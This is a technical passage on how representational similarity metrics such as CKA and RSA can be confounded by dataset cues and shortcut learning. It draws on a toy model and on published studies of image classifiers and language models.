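$$\text{CKA} = \frac{a^2a'^2 + b^2b'^2 + r^2\left(a^2b'^2 + a'^2b^2\right)}{\sqrt{a^4+b^4+2r^2a^2b^2}\ \sqrt{a'^4+b'^4+2r^2a'^2b'^2}}.$$

| Pair | Balanced images | Images matched at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Object-only and cue-only | 0 | 0.81 |
| Object-only and mixed | 0.24 | 0.88 |
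| Cue-only and mixed | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The similarity scores on the matched images make all three networks look alike. Someone who measured only these scores might conclude that the networks had all learned the same thing.

### Similar pixels, similar activations

Bird and background are correlated here because someone assembled the images that way. Confounding can also occur without any correlation with the label. Cui and colleagues showed, using the first layers of networks ruined by random noise, that similar pixels alone can make representations look alike.

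Their correction starts with a third similarity matrix, $K^0$, which contains the dot products between the images' raw pixels. From each network's similarity matrix $K$, they subtract the multiple of $K^0$ that fits it best:

$$dK = K - \hat{\alpha} K^0, \qquad \hat{\alpha} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} K^0_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (K^0_{ij})^2}.$$

"Deconfounded" CKA compares the remainders after discarding any negative eigenvalues, so that the remainders are valid similarity matrices. In the first-layer test, it gave the trained networks higher similarity scores than the ruined ones.

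In a larger experiment on where the correction works, Cui and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and compared each with a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, one block of layers at a time. They counted similarity as detected if it was above the 95% range for pairs of random networks. They made these random networks by either adding heavy noise to the pretrained weights or shuffling them.

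| Block | CKA, noise | CKA, shuffling | Corrected CKA, noise | Corrected CKA, shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 7 and 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The correction helps a great deal in blocks 3 and 4 but hardly at all after that. Cui and colleagues suggest that the deep layers really differ, because ImageNet and CIFAR-10 have different classes. They also acknowledge that in deep layers the effect of the pixels may not add to the rest of the similarity matrix, as the subtraction assumes. They tried subtracting the previous layer's similarity structure instead, which detected more pairs in deep blocks but discards what the earlier layers had already computed. This is a serious limitation for studying shortcuts, because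 the readout uses the deepest layer.

The same paper measured how much the images affect a comparison when the networks stay the same. The researchers made six copies of a network with increasing amounts of noise in their weights, so a sensible metric should always rate a less noisy copy as closer to the original. When the images came from a single source, CKA clearly separated neighbouring copies in 65% of cases. It did so in only 18% of cases when the images came from 19 versions of CIFAR-10, each damaged in a different way, such as by blur or altered contrast. The correction raised these figures to 80% and 29%.

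Deconfounding CKA only slightly improved how well it tracked differences in behaviour. Cui and colleagues took 50 networks trained from different random starts and measured how dissimilar each was to the most accurate one. They then correlated this dissimilarity with the gap in accuracy between the two networks on damaged images. The average rank correlation was 0.139 with ordinary CKA and 0.145 with deconfounded CKA.

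### Cues that mimic the distances between classes

The toy model has only two classes, so a cue that matches the label perfectly produces the same arrangement as the object. Ten classes have 45 distances between them, and a cue can predict every label while arranging the classes quite differently from the objects. A cue raises the RSA score most when classes that look alike also have similar cues. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) call this a second-order confound in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*.

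In their simplest demonstration, Dujmović and colleagues use two systems that aren't neural networks. One compares points in a plane by the distance between them, and the other by the angle between them as seen from the origin. When the points form clusters around (1, 8) and (8, 1), points in different clusters are far apart and lie in different directions, so the two similarity matrices are highly correlated. When the clusters are around (1, 1) and (8, 8), they are still far apart but lie in the same direction, so the correlation is low. Neither system changes between the two cases. The researchers call the misleadingly high score a "mimic effect" and its dependence on the data a "modulation effect".

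They then produced both effects in image classifiers. They trained a VGG-16 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and measured the distances between the ten classes in its representation. Next they trained more VGG-16s on images that each contained one marker pixel, whose position depended on the class. In the "positive" condition, they chose the ten positions so that classes far apart in the first network's representation also had marker pixels far apart in the image. In two other conditions, the pixel distances were either unrelated or negatively related to the class distances.

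All the networks trained with the pixel came to depend on it. They classified images almost perfectly when it was present and did no better than chance when it was absent, while the normally trained network was equally accurate on both. The researchers calculated RSA between the normal network and each of the others, using the last convolutional layer and 50 test images:

| Position of the pixels | Test images without the pixel | Test images with the pixel |
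|---|---|---|
| Positively related to class distances | Low | About as high as between two normal networks |
| Unrelated | Low | Much lower than in the positive condition |
| Negatively related | Low | Lowest |

A network that ignored the pixel therefore looked almost the same as one that used only the pixel. The pixel revealed the class perfectly in all three conditions, so the high score in the first condition must depend on the arrangement of the pixels, not just their link with the label.

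Dujmović and colleagues tested pixel placement on a dataset that neuroscientists have used to compare brains with neural networks. Its six categories form a hierarchy, with human and animal faces and bodies on one side and natural and artificial objects on the other. The researchers placed the telltale pixels by hand according to this hierarchy alone, for example with the animate categories close together. Networks that relied on these pixels matched activity in the human inferior temporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects, about as well as normally trained networks did. Random placements gave significantly lower scores. Outside the laboratory, textures and colours in real photographs may follow the same hierarchy, since cats resemble dogs more than they resemble ships in many ways.

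A similar experiment with macaque recordings gave the same result, although there the researchers chose the positions to fit the brain data. Both findings rest on statistical tests that detected no difference between the scores (p = 0.384 for macaques and 0.647 for humans), reported in the supplement to *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, an earlier version of the paper. Such tests can't establish that the scores are equal, but even a rough match is striking because the networks had learned only where to look for a small mark.

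These experiments show that second-order confounds can produce high scores, but they don't show that this has happened in published comparisons. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the confounds in natural images would be difficult to find. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, a later workshop paper from the same project, argues that such confounds probably exist in the datasets researchers use now.

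### Equivalent networks can also look different

The choice of images can hide a similarity as well as create one. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) studies stimuli with a symmetry, such as arrows that can point in any direction. In its simplest model, four neurons have preferred directions 90 degrees apart. Each responds most strongly to its own direction, more weakly as the arrow turns away, and not at all beyond 90 degrees. Turning all four preferred directions by the same angle $\varphi$ gives a new network that is just as good, because a suitable readout can recover the arrow's direction perfectly from either network.

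The two networks can nevertheless have different similarity matrices. For four test arrows pointing right, up, left and down, the similarity between neighbouring arrows is

$$\sin\varphi\,\cos\varphi,$$

which is 0 when $\varphi = 0$ and 0.5 when $\varphi$ is 45 degrees. Linear CKA between those two networks is 0.82, although they can do exactly the same job. If one turns the four test arrows by 22.5 degrees, the similarity between neighbours becomes 0.35 in both networks and CKA rises to 1. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth make the general point that the choice of test stimuli can either mask or exaggerate such differences.

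They report the same phenomenon in networks trained to encode images. The equivalence holds only for tasks that treat all directions alike, so it would not apply to a classifier that tells upright objects from tilted ones. It is unclear how much this phenomenon lowers scores between large image classifiers, but it is another reason not to take a low score as proof that two networks do different things.

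### How well do scores carry over between datasets?

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* measures how much similarity scores between existing models depend on the dataset. The researchers compared 64 vision models on 23 datasets, including ImageNet, photographs of flowers, satellite images and tissue samples. On each dataset, they calculated linear CKA for all 2,016 pairs of models. They then correlated these scores between pairs of datasets.

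The correlation between two datasets' lists of similarity scores averaged 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. Pairs of models that are relatively similar on one dataset tend to be relatively similar on another, but one list accounts for only about 57% of the variation in the other. Correlation ignores the overall level of the scores, so they can also be much higher on one dataset than on another. Scores varied most across datasets for pairs with middling averages.

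The models' training clearly affected how well their similarities held across image sets. Similarities among self-supervised models held best, and those between models trained on labels and models trained on captions held worst. Architecture and size mattered less. Many of the label-trained models had similar representations on photographs of pets but not on ImageNet, so a researcher could call the same two models similar or dissimilar depending on which photographs they used.

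The link between similarity and accuracy also depended on the dataset. On most datasets that cover a single subject, such as flowers or pets, models with similar representations tended to have similar accuracy. The link was weakest on ImageNet, where many pairs of accurate models had quite different representations. The paper suggests that ImageNet's varied classes and rich backgrounds let models succeed in several ways, including by using contextual cues. This would fit the evidence that ImageNet contains many shortcuts, but the researchers did not measure how much context each dataset offers or which cues the models used.

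### Remedies when the cue is known

The most direct remedy is a cue-balanced set, in which the cue is statistically independent of the label. This makes $r$ zero. Small imbalances have little effect. If the cue matches the label in 60% of images, CKA between the object-only and cue-only networks rises to only 0.04. With more than two classes, independence also prevents the cue from reproducing the distances between classes.

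Balancing the groups can leave too few images. The smallest group in the Waterbirds training set has 56, so drawing equally from all four groups gives at most 224. Two unrelated layers with 2,048 independent neurons each would have a CKA of about 0.90 on 224 images, by the approximation for random noise given earlier. Researchers can use a debiased estimator or make more images by pasting birds onto new backgrounds, although the pasting itself may affect a network in ways unrelated to the shortcut.

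Even when the images are balanced, the score also may not reflect which features two networks have learned. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes an RSA comparison of small networks, each trained to output two known features of varying difficulty. Ideally, networks trained on the same two features would be the most similar, followed by those with one feature in common. The measured similarities differed substantially from this pattern because the networks represented some learned features more strongly than others.

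Researchers can instead hold the cue fixed, for example by using only images with water backgrounds. The toy model shows what this does, and what happens if one holds the label fixed instead:

| Pair | All four groups, balanced | Water backgrounds only | Waterbirds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object-only and cue-only | 0 | Undefined | Undefined |
| Object-only and mixed | 0.24 | 1 | Undefined |
| Cue-only and mixed | 0.97 | Undefined | 1 |

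When every image has a water background, the object-only and mixed networks score 1, which correctly shows that they encode birds in the same way. The cue-only network gives every image the same activation, so centring leaves nothing to compare. Real networks always have some variation left, and CKA rescales it however small it is, so a high score could come from minor details that neither network uses.

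A third possibility is to apply Cui and colleagues' correction to the cue, subtracting the cue's similarity matrix instead of the pixels'. This works poorly when the cue and the object are strongly correlated. In the toy model, subtracting the best-fitting multiple of the cue's matrix removes a share $r^4$ of the squared size of the object-only network's similarity matrix. At a 95% match, that share is 66%, even though the network encodes nothing about the background.

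The subtraction can also remove too little. Suppose one neuron responds to the sum $o + c$. Its similarity matrix contains products of one image's bird value and another's background value, and these remain after the subtraction even on balanced images. Subtracting the neuron's average activation for each background would remove these products in this example, because it corrects the activations rather than the similarities.

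All these methods require a label for the cue in every image, and they control only for cues that researchers have thought of, so balancing the background does not control for a watermark. Each additional cue with two values doubles the number of image groups needed, so ten such cues and two classes would require 2,048 groups. Researchers who know a cue well enough to balance it can often change it directly and measure the effect on each network's predictions.

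### Remedies when the cue is unknown

Comparing networks within a single class requires only the class labels. It holds the bird's class fixed while everything else varies, so the cue-only and mixed networks score 1 (last column of the table). A high score within a class means that the two networks share information beyond the label. That could be the background, but in real photographs it could equally be the bird's species, pose or size. If nearly all waterbirds in the comparison images are on water, the few on land may also determine most of the score.

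Subtracting the label's similarity matrix has a similar purpose, but when the images are matched at 95% it also removes 66% of the cue-only network's structure, for the same reason as before. Subtracting pixel similarity needs no labels, but it suits some cues better than others. Forest and water backgrounds change most of the pixels in an image, so the subtraction may remove part of their effect, along with the effect of genuine features such as the colour of a large bird. A single-pixel cue hardly changes the similarity between two images, so almost all of its effect would remain.

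Untrained networks can provide a baseline, but the result depends on how they are made. If two trained networks are no more similar than two random ones on the same images, we can't infer anything from their score about what they learned. In the third block of the networks that Cui and colleagues tested, ordinary CKA detected every trained pair when they made the random networks by shuffling weights, and none when they made them by adding noise. A score above the baseline doesn't show that two networks share a feature. The object-only and cue-only networks could learn different features in training and still score 0.81 on images matched at 95%.

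Dujmović and colleagues considered counterbalancing, regression and other standard methods for handling confounds, but knew of no statistical method that could completely eliminate unidentified confounds. They recommend comparing systems on a wider variety of datasets and on images designed to make the systems respond differently. If two networks remain similar across many such sets, a single accidental correlation is a less likely explanation, but a cue that accompanies the object in every set would still go unnoticed.

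## Do models with similar representations rely on the same features?

Two models can rely on different features even when their representations are similar, or on the same feature when their representations are very different. A similarity score depends on what a layer in each network encodes and how strongly, but the features a network relies on also depend on its readout, which the metrics don't measure. The better metrics tend to track differences in behaviour, but they can miss a difference in how two networks use a shortcut that both encode.

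In a cue-balanced set of comparison images, the background doesn't predict the bird, but comparing representations on that set doesn't show whether the readout uses the bird or the background.

### How the readout separates similarity from reliance

Two copies of the mixed network from the toy model, which represents each image as $(o, 2c)$, have a CKA of 1 on the four balanced images, and every other metric also gives a perfect match. If one copy's readout labels each image by the sign of $o$ and the other's by the sign of $c$, the copies agree about the waterbird on water and the landbird on land but disagree about the other two images. Swapping the scenery never changes the first copy's labels and always changes the second's.

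Two networks can also rely on the same feature and have low CKA. CKA between the object-only network, $(o, 0)$, and a mixed network that classifies using $o$ is only about 0.24, yet they always predict the same label. Strengthening the background further, to $(o, 10c)$, lowers CKA to 0.01 without changing any predicted labels.

A linear readout multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the results. For a network $(a \cdot o,\ b \cdot c)$, the total is

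$$z = w_o a\, o + w_c b\, c,$$

and the network answers "waterbird" when $z$ is positive. The background decides the label whenever $|w_c b|$ is larger than $|w_o a|$. CKA depends on $a$ and $b$ but not on the weights. In the mixed network, weights of 3 and 1 give $z = 3o + 2c$, which follows the bird, while weights of 1 and 1 give $z = o + 2c$, which follows the background.

### Last-layer retraining

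Researchers can change what a network relies on without changing its representation. Last-layer retraining, proposed by Kirichenko and colleagues, keeps every layer of a trained network except the readout, then fits a new readout on images in which the cue no longer predicts the label. Because the last hidden layer stays the same, any similarity metric would rate the network as identical before and after retraining, whichever images are used for the comparison.

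The behaviour changes a great deal. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, report results for Waterbirds and for UrbanCars, a dataset of car pictures with two shortcuts, the background and an accompanying object. These are averages over a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer:

| | Waterbirds, ordinary training | Waterbirds, retrained readout | UrbanCars, ordinary training | UrbanCars, retrained readout |
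|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 96.8% | 96.1% | 94.7% | 94.1% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 75.8% | 89.8% | 47.7% | 66.2% |
| Remaining influence of the cue | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.68 |

The last row shows how much each network's predictions change when the cue is removed from the image, as a fraction of the change for the original network. By that definition an ordinary network should score exactly 1, so the values of 0.89 and 0.92 are puzzling. Still, the values fall in both columns, which suggests that retraining reduced the networks' reliance on the cue but did not eliminate it.

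The toy model helps to explain why ordinary training can leave a good bird signal unused. Suppose that bird and background always match in training. Many readouts then fit the data equally well, and a penalty on large weights favours the one with the smallest weights. For the mixed network, this readout has $w_o = 0.2$ and $w_c = 0.4$, so

$$z = 0.2\,o + 0.8\,c,$$

and the background determines the label of every mismatched image. Fitting the readout to balanced images instead gives $w_o = 1$ and $w_c = 0$, so $z = o$.

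In general, the readout with the smallest weights gives the bird and the background influence in the ratio $a^2 : b^2$. CKA depends on the same squares, so its emphasis on strong directions is a reasonable guide to reliance when both readouts come from the same kind of confounded training. It is a poor guide when one readout has been retrained or one network has been trained to avoid the shortcut.

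When two features are perfectly correlated, labels alone cannot specify which one a readout should use. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) studies this case by fitting readouts to DINOv2, a self-supervised transformer, on images where bird and background always match. It aims to specify the intended feature through the network's internal representation instead.

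Retraining the readout can only use features the network still encodes. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on pictures of coloured and textured shapes. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, a simple classifier could recover colour almost perfectly from the network's activations, but in some layers it recovered shape less well than it could from an untrained network. Training had therefore weakened the encoding of shape, even though shape was as predictive as colour, and a new readout would be less able to use it.

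### Why easy features dominate the score

Hermann and Lampinen also tested what happens when a network has to learn both an easy and a hard feature. The inputs were lists of 32 zeros and ones rather than images. Half of each list contained the easy feature, which a single layer could extract. The other half contained the hard feature, which depended on a nonlinear combination of values. They used RSA to compare a network trained to output both features with networks trained to produce one label.

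The network trained on both features learned both, yet it closely resembled networks trained when the easy feature predicted the label perfectly. Similarly, the mixed network in the toy model looks almost identical to the cue-only network. If the easy feature is a shortcut, RSA could make a network that has also learned the genuine feature look as if it had learned only the shortcut.

The same experiments show that finding a feature in the activations is stronger evidence that the network uses it when the feature is hard. The easy feature could be recovered fairly well even when it did not predict the label, whereas the hard feature could be recovered reliably only when separate tests showed that the network was using it.

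Networks that rely on the same feature do not always have high similarity scores. Hermann and Lampinen trained networks to classify images by shape, colour or texture, with the three properties uncorrelated. RSA averaged 0.62 between two networks trained on shape, but only 0.41 between two trained on texture. Two untrained networks scored 0.62, so a comparison with untrained networks would not reveal that the texture-trained pair relied on the same feature.

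Relative comparisons worked better. Networks trained on the same property were much more similar than networks trained on different properties. Architecture mattered little by comparison, unlike in Wu and colleagues' study of ImageNet models. Training each network to use one property of simple, balanced images may have made the differences in reliance unusually large.

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann later tested whether features that a network has learned equally well explain equal shares of the variance in its activations. They trained networks to output several independent features. One small network was trained to output a single input value (easy) and whether the sum of four other values was odd or even (hard). It became perfectly accurate on both, but the easy feature explained far more of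 the variance. A plot of the activations along the two highest-variance directions showed two clusters, defined entirely by the easy feature.

Learning order partly explained the gap. When the researchers trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. A network can also compute a hard feature from different intermediate steps, so the feature can appear in the activations in several forms. When the researchers counted every pattern of the relevant inputs as part of the hard feature and trained on it first, the gap disappeared. Two networks that compute the same features could therefore have different similarity structures just because they learned those features in a different order.

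The bias also depends on architecture. Lampinen and colleagues trained image networks to report an object's colour, shape and texture. In convolutional networks without residual connections (links that carry a layer's input past the layer), colour explained the most variance at the final pooling layer. In ResNets, which have these connections, shape explained the most, even though colour was still the easiest to learn. As in the toy model, such differences can lower CKA even when two networks encode the same features. The biases were weaker in the layer just before the output, and nearly vanished there when the task involved relations between objects. The choice of layer could therefore change how much these biases affect a similarity score.

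Low-variance features still affect the output. Lampinen and colleagues shifted a network's activations along the direction that distinguished activations with a feature from those without it. Shifting along the hard feature's direction reversed the network's answers about that feature and, unless the shift was very large, left its answers about the easy one unchanged. The answers about the hard feature also reversed with a smaller shift than those about the easy one.

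Rare cues are especially easy to miss. Lampinen and colleagues found that a feature present in 10% of examples explained less variance than an equally difficult one present in half. This is partly because a property that is nearly always absent varies little. Suppose a watermark appears on 1% of the comparison images, a particular background appears in half of them, and both shift the activations equally far. The watermark then produces about 1/25 as much variance as the background. Because CKA multiplies the variances in the two networks, a match on the watermark counts about 1/640 as much as a match on the background.

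### How high can a score go with information missing?

In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) took five sets of recordings from monkeys' brains and generated random data of the same size. They then adjusted the random data step by step to maximise its similarity to the recordings according to a chosen metric. Along the way, they checked whether a simple classifier could recover the variables of the monkeys' task, such as whether an animal was attending to colour or motion.

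CKA could get close to its maximum before the artificial data encoded those variables as well as the recordings did. The optimisation captured the highest-variance direction first. Optimising for CKA captured directions with less variance only at very high scores, while optimising for Procrustes captured them much earlier. When Cloos and colleagues optimised the two metrics together on one dataset, a high Procrustes score forced CKA to be high, but not the reverse.

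The toy model gives a similar result. The cue-only network does not represent the bird at all, but its CKA with the mixed network is 0.97. Cloos and colleagues' version of Procrustes measures the angle between the two representations after the best rotation. Here the angle is about 27 degrees out of a possible 90, which gives a score of about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The missing bird lowers the Procrustes score more than it lowers CKA, but a score of 0.7 doesn't show which feature is missing.

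There was no general threshold for a good score. The optimised data needed a Procrustes score only a little above 0.5 to recover most of the task information in one set of recordings, but above 0.8 in another. The optimised data sometimes encoded the task better than the original recordings did.

### Cues that networks encode but may not use

Two networks often encode the same cue even when only one of them has learned it as a shortcut. *Representation Is Not Reliance* (Gröbner, Arnold and Clement, ICML workshop, 2026) examined this by searching a shortcut-trained model for recurring visual patterns, which the paper calls concepts. Some concepts predicted the label in data with the shortcut but stopped predicting it when the data changed.

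The researchers then looked for the same concepts in a model trained without the biased data and found that they still formed distinct, localised patterns. When the researchers restored the original link between shortcut and label in the data, the concepts became predictive again in this model too. A concept can therefore predict the label just because the dataset links the two, whether or not the model uses it. To test whether the model used the concepts, the researchers weakened them and found that the model's reliance changed. Both models encode the concepts, so a similarity metric would count this overlap whether or not both models relied on them.

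Good test accuracy does not rule out reliance on a cue. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) trained networks to recognise squares, ovals and hearts. Squares tended to appear on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. When position matched shape in about 60% of the training images, the networks did slightly better on balanced test images than networks trained without the bias. Their activations still showed faint similarities between images with shapes in the same position. The networks may also have used position in borderline cases. Of six sampled images that one network was undecided about labelling "square", three showed other shapes on the left, where squares usually appeared.

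One way to look for harmful reliance is to check whether the representation keeps the cue and the task separate. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, tried this with two small language models. Singh trained one simple classifier to predict the task label from a layer's activations and another to predict the shortcut, then measured how closely the two classifiers' weights pointed in the same direction:

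$$\text{entanglement} = \left|\cos(w_{\text{task}}, w_{\text{shortcut}})\right|.$$

In one experiment, negative film reviews were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. In another, negative and positive reviews began with different speaker labels. The models encoded both cues, but the entanglement in Llama reached 0.28 with capitals and only 0.007 with speaker labels, where 0 means that the two directions are perpendicular. Accuracy also fell more with capitals. When 99% of the training examples contained the cue, Llama scored 51 percentage points lower on reviews without capitals than on reviews with them.

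However, the corresponding gap for speaker labels was still 30 points, despite almost no entanglement. For a third cue, word overlap between two sentences, the gap was only 15 points although the entanglement was greater. The toy model shows how this can happen. On balanced images, the best classifiers for bird and background in the mixed network use separate coordinates, so their entanglement is 0 even if the network's own readout uses only the background.

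A cue may also occupy separate neurons in one network and share neurons with other features in another. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) introduces a "neuron spurious score", which estimates how much a neuron depends on spurious features. In both convolutional networks and vision transformers, these features were partly separate from the others, to a degree that varied with the architecture. Metrics that ignore rotation, such as CKA and Procrustes, cannot show this difference. It matters when editing a network, because deleting a single neuron would cleanly remove a background cue only if the network keeps that cue separate.

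The place where a network encodes a cue may not be where the cue affects its predictions. Wang and Lu ran networks on an image and on a copy without the cue. One layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the copy, and checked whether this changed the prediction as much as removing the cue from the image did. In most cases the effects matched in the early layers but stopped matching at a median of 57% to 66% of the network's depth. The difference between the two sets of activations had usually begun to spread beyond the cue's location before that.

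Gröbner and colleagues could still trace localised concepts through most of the network. The findings are compatible, because a cue can remain detectable in its original location after its effect has spread elsewhere. Some loss of local control is also inevitable in a transformer that classifies images from a single global token, because the readout receives only that token and Wang and Lu don't count it as part of the cue's location. A metric that compares activations position by position could therefore detect the same cue in two networks without measuring how it affects either prediction.

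### Do similar representations predict similar behaviour?

Some similarity metrics track models' behaviour better than others. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni et al., 2024) compared 19 vision models on 20 datasets. Some datasets kept ImageNet's labels but altered the images, including one that put shape and texture in conflict, and others introduced new tasks. The study compared the similarity of the models' representations with ten measures of similarity in behaviour, such as error consistency and which classes each model confused.

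Procrustes and linear CKA agreed best with the behavioural measures, while linear regression agreed only moderately. This agreement is good evidence that representational similarity contains information about behaviour, and it supports choosing CKA or Procrustes over regression for comparing behaviour. Soft matching, which did well in Wu and colleagues' test of separating model families, was again the best at separating convolutional networks from transformers, so the best metric for telling architectures apart is not necessarily the best for comparing behaviour.

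But the test could not detect disagreement between two networks with the same representation and different readouts, because Bo and colleagues fitted a new linear readout to each model's activations for every task. Two copies of the mixed network would get the same new readout and count as behaving identically, even if their original readouts relied on different features. The comparison also included untrained models, which Procrustes and CKA were particularly good at separating from trained ones. The large difference between trained and untrained models may account for part of these metrics' agreement with behaviour. Cui and colleagues found only a weak link between CKA and behaviour among networks that differed just in their random initialisation.

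A statistic designed for a known shortcut can do much better. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) studied models that control a robot using camera images and written instructions. In training, each of two tasks had its own camera viewpoint, so a model could identify the task from the viewpoint and ignore the instruction. The researchers then paired the instruction for one task with the viewpoint of the other and recorded how often the robot attempted the task that matched the viewpoint.

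They also calculated an "action margin" from the model's final-layer activations, without running the robot. Let $h$ be the activations for a crossed input, $t$ the average activations for the training pair with the same instruction, and $v$ the average for the training pair with the same viewpoint. The margin is

$$m = \frac{\lVert h - t \rVert - \lVert h - v \rVert}{\lVert t - v \rVert}.$$

The margin is positive when the crossed input looks more like the viewpoint's usual task, and negative when it looks more like the task in the instruction. Across 21 settings (seven models, each with three differences in viewpoint), the margin had a rank correlation of 0.83 (Kendall's tau) with how often the robot took the shortcut. If there were no ties, about nine out of ten pairs of settings would be in the same order under both measures. The 21 settings are not independent, because each model appears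 three times.

The action margin works partly because the crossed inputs separate the cue from the task. It also compares activations within a single model, so differences in architecture don't interfere. But it doesn't measure similarity between two networks, and researchers must know the cue to use it.

The statistic also doesn't measure how a network turns activations into an action. For the toy model, with "waterbird on land" as the crossed input, the formula gives $(b - a)/\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$. This is −1 for the object-only network, 1 for the cue-only network and 0.45 for the mixed network, whichever coordinate its readout uses. Gerigk and colleagues rescale each activation before calculating distances, which would change the mixed network's result to 0 but still not show which coordinate its readout uses. The statistic may work for the robot models because their final action activations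 are already close to the chosen movement.

An analysis of earlier layers supports this explanation. The researchers blocked the flow of information from the image to the action activations, one layer at a time. In the early layers, visual information generally pushed the activations towards the shortcut. In the later layers of some models, the instruction pushed them back, but in models prone to the shortcut, this correction was weak or even pushed them further towards it. Models that encode the same cue early on can therefore act differently because of how their later layers process it.

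### Decision variable correlation

Decision variable correlation compares only the part of each representation that helps to separate two classes. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, developed the method to compare neural networks with monkeys' brains, but it can also compare two networks. It has four steps:

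1. Choose two classes, such as cars and planes, and reduce each network's activations to the 25 directions with the highest variance.
2. In each network, find the direction that best separates the two classes relative to the variation within them.
3. Record each image's position along that direction. This is its decision variable, which shows how strongly the activations favour one class over the other.
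4. Within each class, correlate the two networks' decision variables across the images. Repeat this for every pair of classes and average the results.

Calculating the correlation within a class matters because any two accurate networks would put most cars on one side and most planes on the other. Within the cars, the correlation shows whether both networks place the same cars nearest to and farthest from the planes. Eight classes make 28 pairs, and each pair gives two correlations, so the average includes 56 values.

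Noise in the estimated decision variables lowers the correlation. To correct for this, Qian and colleagues divide each network's neurons into two halves and calculate a decision variable from each half. They then divide the geometric mean of the correlations between the networks by the geometric mean of the correlations between halves of the same network. If these means are 0.4 and 0.8, for example, the corrected value is 0.5.

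The method handles one of the toy problems well. Suppose that some birds show the features of their type more clearly than others, so $o$ varies within each class. On balanced images, the background doesn't help separate waterbirds from landbirds, so the best direction in the mixed network uses only $o$. The resulting decision variables have a correlation of 1 with those of the object-only network, whereas CKA would be low because of the background.

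The result still depends on the comparison images. If the background matches the bird in 95% of them and $o$ has a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class, the best direction in the mixed network also uses the background. The correlation with the object-only network then falls to about 0.7, although neither network has changed.

Qian and colleagues tested 43 networks trained on ImageNet, using pictures of objects placed on natural scenes. Networks correlated much more strongly with others from the same architectural family than with those from different families, so even the parts of their representations that are relevant to the decision differed by architecture. Networks trained to resist tiny, deliberate changes to images were highly consistent with one another. Networks were about as consistent with each other as two monkeys were (0.57), but the average correlation between a network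 and a monkey was 0.29, and it tended to be lower for networks that were more accurate on ImageNet.

These correlations do not show whether two networks use the same features, because the method finds the best direction for the task rather than the direction each network's readout uses. Two copies of the mixed network get a correlation of 1 even if one classifies the bird and the other classifies the background. Researchers could avoid this by using the difference between a network's output scores for the two classes as its decision variable. Among images of waterbirds, the background would then affect one copy's scores but not the other's. However, this method would compare outputs, so it would no longer require a metric for comparing internal representations.

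## Does agreement between models show that a feature is genuine?

Agreement between models is good evidence that a feature is genuine only if the models would probably have disagreed about a shortcut. Models trained on the same photographs often agree on shortcuts too, because an accidental correlation in the photographs affects all of them. Some researchers nevertheless expect capable models to converge on an accurate representation of the world. If they are right, a feature that many capable models share is more likely to be genuine.

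Here, two models agree on a feature when both rely on it. Most evidence for convergence is about similar representations, so it mainly shows that models encode the same things.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", even when their training data, objectives and types of input differ. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Here, photographs and captions are the shadows, and the events behind them are the objects.

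The researchers give three reasons to expect convergence. Each additional task rules out some representations, leaving fewer that can handle all the tasks. Larger models are more likely to come close to the best representation, if there is one. And networks tend towards simple solutions, perhaps more strongly as they grow.

The evidence from Huh and colleagues includes a comparison of 78 vision models, based on how much their nearest neighbours overlapped on photographs of places. Models that did well on more tasks resembled each other more. Huh and colleagues also compared vision models with language models, giving the vision models images from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. Better language models were more similar to the vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. With ten neighbours per item, a score of 0.16 means that two models share 1.6 of them on average.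 Two random lists drawn from about 1,000 items would share 0.1, so the overlap is well above chance, but most of the neighbours differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference between the models.

They also give a mathematical argument about contrastive learning, in which a model learns to tell observations that occur close together from random pairs. In an idealised world where every observation corresponds to exactly one event, the dot product of two representations approaches, up to a constant,

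$$K(a, b) = \log \frac{P(a, b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

This is positive when $a$ and $b$ occur together more often than they would by chance. Photographs and captions of the same events give the same values, so models of either should converge.

The formula measures correlation, and shortcuts are correlations. The Waterbirds training set has 1,057 waterbirds on water, but would have 288 if bird and background were independent. With bird and background as the two observations, $K$ is $\log(1057/288)$, or 1.30, in the training set and 0 in the balanced test set. Two models that learned the training value would agree with each other and describe their training data correctly, even though the background is not part of what "waterbird" means. Real ducks also spend much of their time on water, so even a perfect model of the world would contain the association.

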